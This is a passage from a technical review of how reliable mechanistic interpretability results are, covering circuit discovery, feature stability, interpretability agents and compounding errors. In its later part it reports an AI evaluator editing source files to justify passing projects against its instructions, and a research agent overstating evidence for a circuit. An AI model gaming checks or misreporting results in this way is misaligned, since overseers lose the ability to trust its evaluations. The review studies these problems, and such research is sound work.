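A general rate would also require agreement on what counts as a false positive when a model has backup components. Méloux and colleagues give the example of an OR gate whose two inputs, A and B, both copy the model's input. Circuits with A alone, B alone or both are all perfectly faithful. Better statistics cannot be used to identify the correct one, because none of the three matches the model's output by chance.

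A different experiment can tell the candidate circuits apart. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which experiments will separate the candidates. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every circuit that fits the evidence, instead of picking one, until researchers know which experiments to run.

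## Do the results hold across prompts, training runs and models?

Researchers would like to build a catalogue of mechanisms, so that a circuit found in one study can help explain other models or sets of prompts. This works only if the results hold after small changes, such as a different sample of prompts, and large ones, such as a different model.

### Different versions of the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They used IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding, in which a model reads a list of which object is in which box, then has to name the object in one of the boxes. They made 32 versions of these tasks by changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences.

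They ran EAP-IG on each version of a task, kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, and tested that circuit on other versions of the same task. The table shows for how many pairs of versions the circuit transferred, meaning that one version's circuit worked about as well on the second version as the second version's own circuit did. It combines results from GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

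| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. Some of the failures on it were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

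Other failures may be small, because any shortfall larger than the noise expected from the choice of test prompts counted as a failure. That noise estimate leaves out variation from searching again with new prompts. When transfer works in only one direction, one version's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two may only partly overlap.

Rai and colleagues also mixed two different tasks in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition and 0.60 on entity binding. The circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. A high faithfulness score therefore does not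 show that all the prompts use the same mechanism.

Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar edge scores before the search, then find a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, which still need testing.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Makou and colleagues found the opposite problem, circuits that look different but seem to do the same thing. Their main task was copying, in which the model has to produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They made four sets of prompts, each using tokens from a different frequency band in the training data, and a fifth set that drew tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

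The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, but differences between the lists of edges don't show that the models copy rare words by a special route. Edges found in only one frequency band also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern.

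A failure to find a difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from memory". Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the usual analysis detected the difference. The analysis could still miss very small effects, differences between word positions, or differences between features inside a component.

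The result also depends on how strictly researchers evaluate a circuit. A common approach keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if any of them belongs to the circuit. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections, so it can make an incomplete circuit look complete.

The two studies are compatible because Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the problem, while Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens appeared in it. In Rai and colleagues' study, all nine pairs transferred in both directions on sequence completion, the task most like copying.

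Both studies also suggest that the overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they share a mechanism. In Rai and colleagues' tests, the median Jaccard overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative than comparing their edges.

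### Sampling and analysts' settings

Even for the same task, the circuit found depends on which prompts are sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset, each the same size as the original but with some prompts repeated and others left out.

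The circuits from different bootstrap samples had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.79 when the researchers generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. These averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

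Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. But the algorithm then applies a cutoff, and an edge whose score is within 10% of the cutoff can easily move in or out of the circuit.

Results also depend on the analyst's settings, and AI agents that run the analysis add further variation. Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants from the EAP family on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. On the Greater-Than task, a variant that summed scores across prompts and used mean ablation found a circuit of 28 edges. Another, which took the median score and used signals from corrupted prompts, found a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges.

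However, these circuits are tiny, and many of them did not work. On IOI, each of the seven gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Disagreement among failed circuits is weak evidence of how much working ones would vary.

Punzo and colleagues got much steadier results in their study of words for people and things. They repeated the search with three samples of 500 prompts, and the circuits they found had an overlap of 0.8 to 1 in all four models. Their prompts follow a single template, they searched only on prompts where the model showed a clear preference, and their circuits are much larger. Any of these differences might explain the steadier results.

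Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its overlap averages above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges.

### When more data cannot settle the question

A larger sample reduces noise, but it does not help if several explanations fit the model equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Méloux and others listed every candidate explanation of some toy networks. Several circuits passed the usual tests, and so did several high-level accounts of what the networks compute.

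For example, suppose a small network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has four internal units, which I label by when they are active.

| Inputs | Either | Both | First only | Second only | Either − Both | First only + Second only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

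The output unit adds the last two columns and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. Each of these columns gives the right answer by itself. A circuit with just the units Either and Both therefore reproduces the network perfectly under zero ablation, and so does a circuit with just First only and Second only. The two circuits have no units in common and work in different ways. More data would not help us choose between them, because these four inputs are the only ones possible.

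A single circuit can also have more than one description. One analyst might say that the first circuit checks whether at least one input is on, then rules out the case where both are. Another might read a 0 from Either as "both inputs are off" and say that the circuit checks whether the inputs match, then outputs 1 if they don't. Both descriptions predict the same output for every input and every change to the two units.

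The choice between these descriptions may not matter much, but finding only one of the circuits is a problem for anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off, because removing either circuit alone changes nothing.

In a real model, non-identifiability is hard to tell from ordinary noise. Méloux and colleagues say the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since better estimates or more data might reduce the instability.

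### Training the dictionary again

Pipelines that use features have another source of variation, because SAE training starts from random numbers and a different seed can produce different features from the same model and data. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its cosine similarity to some feature in that SAE was at least 0.7.

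On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to this average. Many reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

The unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The two groups' labels also differed. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 identified a feature's group from its label alone with 88% accuracy.

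A feature can disappear even though the new SAE still represents the same information. Suppose one SAE learns three features at right angles to one another, and a second SAE learns a feature that points equally between them. Its cosine similarity with each of the three is 1/√3, or 0.58, so it counts as a new feature even though it lies within the space that the original three span.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this on a larger scale. Unstable features occupied a space with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full activation space, compared with 80% to 81% for stable features. The main directions from one run also described the unstable features in other runs well. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, because even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length.

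Stable subspaces are only a partial solution for circuit discovery, because an attribution graph is built from individual features. If one of those features is unstable, another researcher who trains a new dictionary may not find it. These results come from SAEs, and the transcoders used to build most attribution graphs could be either more or less stable than SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across several runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs and contained more stable features.

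### Comparing models

When researchers compare models, they often have to change the prompts or tools as well. Punzo and colleagues used one method on four models, and the circuit in Qwen 3 4B contained 1.74% of the edges, a much smaller share than in the other three. This seems to show that Qwen does the task more compactly.

Counting all connections between the same two components as one, the circuits had 12,017 edges in Qwen, 16,806 in Llama 3.2 3B, 4,992 in Gemma 3 4B and 1,342 in GPT-2 small. Qwen's circuit is the second largest, but its percentage is low because Qwen has about 690,000 possible edges, far more than Gemma or GPT-2 small.

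The prompts also differed between models, because each main search used only the sentence pairs that its model handled correctly, which were between 45% and 50% of the total. Punzo and colleagues also ran a search on a shared set of pairs, which allows a fairer comparison.

The circuits transferred unevenly to new sentences. When only the sentences changed and the possible answers stayed the same, accuracy was 95% for GPT-2 small's circuit, 91% for Llama's, 70% for Gemma's and 33% for Qwen's, while every full model scored at least 84%. When the possible answers changed too, no circuit scored above 52%. Punzo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's circuit may be more sensitive to new data because it is small, but it is small only as a percentage of the full model.

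Differences in tools are a bigger concern in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which compares four sizes of Qwen 3. The paper studies a memory system with three steps: Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update or delete a fact, or change nothing, and Read answers a question from the stored facts.

For each step, the researchers set the circuit's ten most recurrent features to zero and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. The last three columns show how much this effect differed from the effect of zeroing random features in the same layers.

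| Model | Transcoder type | Features per model dimension | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | sparser | 160 | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | standard | 64 | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8B | standard | 40 | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | sparser | 32 | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

The paper concludes that circuits for managing memories appear in smaller models than circuits for extracting or using facts. But the transcoders also differ between models. Those for the smallest and largest models use fewer active features than the others. All the transcoders have 163,840 features, so the smallest model has five times as many features per dimension as the largest. If a larger dictionary splits one job among more features, removing ten of them will have less effect.

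To rule out a difference in transcoder quality, the researchers compared each model with its replacement model on 50 prompts per step. The most probable next token was the same on 98.7% of prompts for the 0.6B and 14B models and 97.3% for the other two. The next-token probabilities were also very similar.

This check is not sufficient because it compares only outputs, and a transcoder can produce the right output through the wrong features, as Olah's toy model showed. It also cannot show whether ten features are enough. In the 8B model, the effect for Write rose from 0.131 with five features to 0.358 with 100, but the published comparison of feature counts leaves out the 0.6B model.

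Another reason for doubt is that all the graphs come from cases where the model did the step correctly, so the 0.6B model must have extracted those facts somehow, even though the test did not find the circuit. Attention heads may have done much of the extraction, which the tracing method could miss because it holds attention fixed. The paper therefore limits its negative result to the part of the computation that runs through the MLP layers.

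Other results make it less likely that the effect comes only from the tool. The same transcoders did reveal a Manage circuit in the 0.6B model, and the sparser type revealed a Write circuit in the 14B model. Gemma 3 showed the same order. At one billion parameters, the effects were 0.27 for Manage, 0.06 for Write and 0.05 for Read. At four billion, they were 0.41, 0.29 and 0.33.

However, the 0.6B Qwen model did show a clear effect for Write with a different memory system, so the order depends partly on the task's format. Using both types of transcoder on the same model, or repeating the comparison with the models' own neurons, would be a better check on the tools.

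### Keeping only the edges that repeat

One way to deal with unstable results is to keep only what many versions of the analysis have in common. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) builds one attribution graph, prunes it with several thresholds and keeps the edges that remain every time. On one prompt, three settings gave graphs with 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The consensus also had 625 edges, so it was the same as the smallest graph, and requiring agreement removed no further edges.

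With 25 settings, including the one that had produced 625 edges, 180 edges remained, so this time the requirement did remove some. The 180 edges carried 72% of the original graph's influence on the output, compared with 78% for the 625.

Parekh also tested whether the consensus graph identified important places in the model. Parekh zeroed a random half of the model's internal signals, then restored some of them. On 17 of 20 prompts, restoring signals at places in the consensus graph helped more than restoring comparable signals elsewhere. When Parekh replaced the signals with ones from other prompts instead of zeros, restoring those in the consensus graph helped more on only 13 of 20, although the average gain was still clearly positive.

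The main limitation is that the 25 versions differ only in their pruning thresholds, so an error in the transcoder or the original graph can appear in all of them. The method can also discard real structure. In the run with three settings, edges that appeared under only one or two settings carried 45% of the influence. Parekh suggests showing the most influential of these edges as possible alternative routes.

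### Guarantees against changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses variation in the data instead. Its four-step method works with any discovery algorithm.

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the circuit includes each part.
4. Keep a part if a statistical test shows that its true inclusion rate is above a threshold τ. Parts that are absent that often count as reliably excluded, and the method leaves the rest undecided and out of the circuit.

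Suppose p is 0.6, τ is 0.95 and someone replaces one example. The random deletion removes that example 60% of the time, and then the replacement makes no difference. It can therefore change at most 40% of the votes, so a part with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. Two replacements could change up to 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the votes, so the guarantee covers only one. In general, it covers r changes, where r is the largest whole number for which

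pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after these changes, but they prove only that the majority vote does. A part's share of the vote could fall from 96% to 94%, which would still be a majority but too low to keep the part in the circuit.

For image models, the main guarantee covers one change. For GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task, the guarantees cover between 8 and 59 changes. The larger guarantees require a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. About 37% of runs would contain no prompts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A part cannot appear in 95% of runs unless these empty runs also return it, so the result depends on how the software handles them.

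The certified circuits in GPT-2 small had 38% to 75% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were just as accurate on held-out prompts of the same kind. But a circuit can be accurate without matching the model. On a harder version of IOI with added distractions, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time and the full model only 79%, so the circuit failed to reproduce many of the model's errors. In the image tests, Anani and colleagues scored each circuit only on images from its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would get a perfect score.

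A stable result can still be wrong in the same way every time. If plain EAP misses both inputs of an OR gate in nearly every resampled run, the certification method will mark those inputs as reliably excluded, even though the model uses them.

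## Can AI agents replace the human analyst?

Even a circuit that turns up in every run is only a list of parts, and someone still has to work out what they do together. This is slow for attribution graphs. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst. Some automated systems replace this work with a fixed series of steps, while others use an AI agent that chooses its own experiments, as a person would.

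### Grouping neurons by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed pipeline that starts from an attribution graph of Llama 3.1 8B's own neurons. The pipeline gives each neuron an attribution profile, which records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

The pipeline groups neurons that are similar both in what they respond to and in how they affect the output. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words (similarity 0.9) but have nearly unrelated effects on the output (0.1). An ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, so the neurons probably end up in different groups. The researchers choose the number of groups.

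Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two descriptions into a short label. To score a description, another model uses it to predict the group's profile. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the automated descriptions of inputs scored about the same as a human expert's (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78), and the automated descriptions of outputs scored higher (0.81 against 0.65). This test is correlational, and it favours the automated descriptions because the model that supplied the scores was also used to select the best of 20.

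Arora and colleagues also ran causal tests. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. But 22 of the 25 groups they tested on this prompt changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points. Some of those 22 had labels about other places, such as "Hawaii Hilo".

They then studied a prompt that can get Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 answers. The table shows how this rate changed when they switched a group off or doubled its activity.

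| Group's label | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

These groups clearly affect the answer, but their labels don't reliably describe how. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it, which is the opposite of what the labels suggest. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group is responsible for following instructions in general.

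### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo group the features of a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. A language model writes four or five probe prompts that resemble the original but mention other concepts. The pipeline records where each feature is most active in each probe, and fixed rules turn this pattern into a role and a name. For example, one feature peaks in the probes on "is", "the" or "as", whichever comes just before "capital", so the rules name it "Say (capital)". From the Dallas prompt alone, where it peaks on "is", it might seem to detect that word.

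On the Dallas prompt, the pipeline sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. These groups carry 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for a hand-labelled graph, though that graph contains only 21 features. Processing one such prompt takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics processor.

In the main evaluation, a causal test, the researchers weakened the groups for one answer, strengthened those for another, and checked whether Gemma switched to the second. With Austin as the new answer, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the human-made groups for 38. This is a weak comparison with human work because only the Austin groups had a human version, and the pipeline produced the groups for the other 49 states in both cases.

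Across all pairs, the swaps worked for 73% of US states and 78% of book characters, but only 42% of companies' products and 19% of paintings. Random features from the same layers worked at most 8% of the time. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and, if necessary, a range of strengths, then counted the best result. They did the same for the random features, so the difference is convincing. But the success rates overstate how often a single intervention, chosen in advance from the labels, would work.

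The controls also showed that a drop in the original answer is weak evidence for a label. In three of the four subject areas, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. This matters for ADAG, whose tests of groups did not include random groups for comparison.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave the analyst's job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received 20 prompts and a list of the components in a known circuit. For each component, it could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and see which next tokens the component's output makes more likely. After each round of results, it proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per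 component, and Claude then grouped the components by function.

The evaluation used six published circuit analyses. Two covered IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others covered choosing a later year, completing acronyms, naming an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit.

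The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the experts. It also did no better overall than a much simpler baseline, in which Claude Opus 4.1 received the results of a standard set of experiments and wrote its explanation in one pass.

The scoring rule may hide some differences between the two systems. The judge only had to pick the closest published description, so an explanation could contain errors and still be matched to the right one. The later-year circuit has just two descriptions to choose from, one for attention heads and one for MLP layers.

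### Why matching published answers is weak evidence

The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 pieces of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It might do so more reliably on IOI prompts, but the label is too simple to describe the head's behavior in general.

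The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. In its published description, 40 "value fetcher" heads look up the object in the requested box. Only 12 of these heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of 500 examples, and one did so in 2% of them. An agent that correctly described that head's behaviour could lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

Checking whether an agent reached the same conclusion also doesn't measure how well it investigated. Haklay and colleagues' agent wrote new prompts to challenge its hypotheses, for example by replacing the people in IOI sentences with companies. The one-pass baseline could not do this, but it got the same credit for the same answer.

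Finally, the model may have memorised the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 could list the main heads in the IOI circuit and their roles without running experiments or searching the web. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, seldom used the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. On the box-tracking task, Claude said it did not know the published circuit but guessed a broadly similar mechanism.

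### Memory or evidence?

To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the IOI task. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed them with the originals:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Both systems' accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude were only reciting the paper, its accuracy should hardly depend on α, so memory alone cannot explain their results.

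Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 82% of its attention on "Mary" and 2% on each of nine other tokens. At α = 0.7, "Mary" usually gets 0.3 × 82% + 0.7 × 2% = 26%, while a random token gets 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 82% = 58%. In any one prompt, the wrong token gets the most attention. But if the shuffling differs between prompts, that token keeps changing while the right name consistently gets about 26%, so a careful reader can still find the pattern. Good performance at this noise level could therefore come from either memory or evidence.

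The test also does not show whether memory helps Claude interpret evidence. A model that knows the seven classes of IOI heads may need little evidence to choose among them, but it would not have that advantage on a new circuit.

### Swapping heads to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that control where the heads attend and, separately, the weights that control what the heads copy, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed each time. The average of the two changes is the distance between the heads.

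A silhouette score then compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean tighter, better-separated groups. The table shows the average scores.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
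| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping, but neither was clearly better than the other, and their scores varied a lot between runs. The measure's rank correlation with grouping accuracy, judged against the published groups, was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 in Pythia-160M. Even the published groups for object colours scored close to zero, so either those groups are poor or the measure doesn't capture what their heads have in common.

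Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept. It evaluates only the grouping, so a tight group with a completely wrong description would still get a high score.

### Circuits that the models have not read about

A newer test avoids most of the memorisation problem. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 planted circuits from InterpBench, leaving out its IOI models. The circuits have 163 components whose roles are known from the programs behind them. The agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role, and writes code to test that proposal by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times.

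The table shows results for four language models running HyVE. For the first column, the agent had to choose one of five general roles, such as "mapper" or "aggregator". GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the written descriptions and the agent's account of the whole task, and the lower score counted.

| Model | Correct role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
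| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention heads and 43 components labeled "aggregator" or "router", which suggests that these are the same components. If so, an agent could get 104 of 163 roles (64%) right without running an experiment, by calling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper. The agents' descriptions of the components are a better test, and they are often only partly right.

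The agents were weakest at validation. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests of those hypotheses, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code but weaker tests.

Khan and colleagues also compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two systems identified the task equally often on 31 circuits, but Claude Code intervened on the model for only 15 of them. For 12 it relied on observation alone, and for the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. An agent can therefore reach the right answer without investigating the mechanism, even when it has not memorised the circuit.

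In a small test on an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, human raters judged Claude's descriptions correct for eight of ten components, GPT-5.4's for six and Gemini's for one. Gemini had the best description score on the planted circuits, so success on those may not carry over to ordinary models. Gemini's main mistake was treating signals that correlated with the answer as causes of it.

The newer test is better evidence than Haklay and colleagues' results that agents can assist an analyst, because the agents explained many circuits they could not have recalled from memory. It does not show that agents can replace the analyst, because the planted circuits average two components and the agent does not have to find the circuit itself. Agents have improved since these studies and probably write fewer broken experiments now, but higher scores for final answers would not show whether they also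 test their explanations better.

### Checking the finished research

Agents can also check interpretability research, including work by other agents. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent on Claude Code to rerun the code behind a report and compare the results with the report's claims. They tested it on 30 projects, of which 20 came from an AI research agent and ten were human researchers' code repositories. Half of the agent's projects replicated published work, and the other half explored open questions.

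In one report, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed IOI circuit, but the circuit's performance was −4.2% of the full model's, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its memory of the published result. In another project, removing the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important.

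More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the conclusions matched the results. All 20 agent-written projects failed to report adequate measures of statistical uncertainty, as did four of the ten human ones. But the evaluation was strict, because a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of the evaluator. Some of the reproducibility failures were coding errors that the research agent fixed later in the same project. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false.

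Human experts using the same checklist agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, or 77%, and reported 51 others. Some of those 51 may not be real, and if none were, 57% of its reports would be correct (67 of 118). The experts rated its evaluations highly, but they were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer.

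In one of the 20 problems that only people caught, a report gave +0.13 as a neuron's average effect across several tasks, but the number came from a single translation task.

MechEvalAgent also tended to pass projects when the checklist was ambiguous. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions prohibited this, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files.

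Rerunning the code can expose a claim that the results do not support, but it cannot correct a misleading experiment. If zero ablation makes the wrong circuit score better, an exact replication will reproduce that error.

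## How do errors build up from one stage to the next?

Most of the tests described so far check one stage of the pipeline at a time. But an explanation of how a model does something depends on several stages, and a mistake in any of them can make the explanation wrong.

Suppose an account of a mechanism is right only if five steps all succeed. The dictionary has to contain the relevant features, the search has to select them, the labels have to describe them correctly, the analyst has to group them by role, and the final explanation has to be correct about how the groups work together. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the account is right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 80% per step, this falls to about 33% (0.8⁵).

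Suppose a catalogue contains 1,000 accounts, each produced in five steps that are independently right 90% of the time. About 590 accounts would be entirely right. Of the 410 wrong ones, about 328 would contain only one wrong step, so most would be largely correct. For 90% of the accounts to be entirely right, each step would need to be right about 98% of the time. Labelling may also involve many separate chances to fail. If a circuit has 20 labels, each independently right 90% of the time, all 20 would be right only 12% of the time.

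### What if the errors are not independent?

If each of the five steps fails on 100 of the 1,000 accounts, between 500 and 900 accounts will be correct. The total is 500 if no two steps fail on the same account, and 900 if all five fail on the same 100. Some overlap seems likely, since a prompt that the dictionary represents badly will probably cause errors in the search and the labels too.

However, the 59% figure doesn't require the steps to be independent if each 90% is measured on cases where all the earlier steps were right, because the probabilities then multiply exactly. Some existing tests are close to this. For example, Haklay and colleagues gave their agent the components of a known circuit, so their results show how well it explains a correct circuit but not what it does with a wrong one.

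The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake later. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how well later checks work in a different kind of pipeline, in which four AI agents produced financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first step and counted how many of the errors survived to the final report.

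| Checks | Errors that survived |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| Once, at the end | 58.4% |
| After each of the first three agents | 16.2% |

The comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because nobody could correct the errors that the final check flagged. But errors did become harder to detect. Without the source documents, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them after the first agent and 50.9% after the last. By then, a wrong figure might have been used to calculate a percentage change, which then appeared in a plausible sentence. A wrong feature label could likewise become harder to detect once it was part of an account of a circuit.

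The early checks also compared the figures with reference values, which interpretability researchers rarely have. Even so, the three checks together caught only 76.9% of the errors, hardly more than the first check alone. Individually, they caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7%, so they would have caught 89% together if they had missed errors independently. All three used the same matching method, so they tended to miss the same errors.

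### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will both miss only 4% if they are independent. Two copies of the same model may both miss up to 20%. In between, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table applies this to the 410 wrong accounts, assuming that the checkers never reject a correct one. The two middle correlations come from experiments described below.

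| Correlation | Both miss | Wrong accounts left | Share of remaining accounts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 | 3% |
| 0.21 | 7% | 30 | 5% |
| 0.56 | 13% | 53 | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 82 | 12% |

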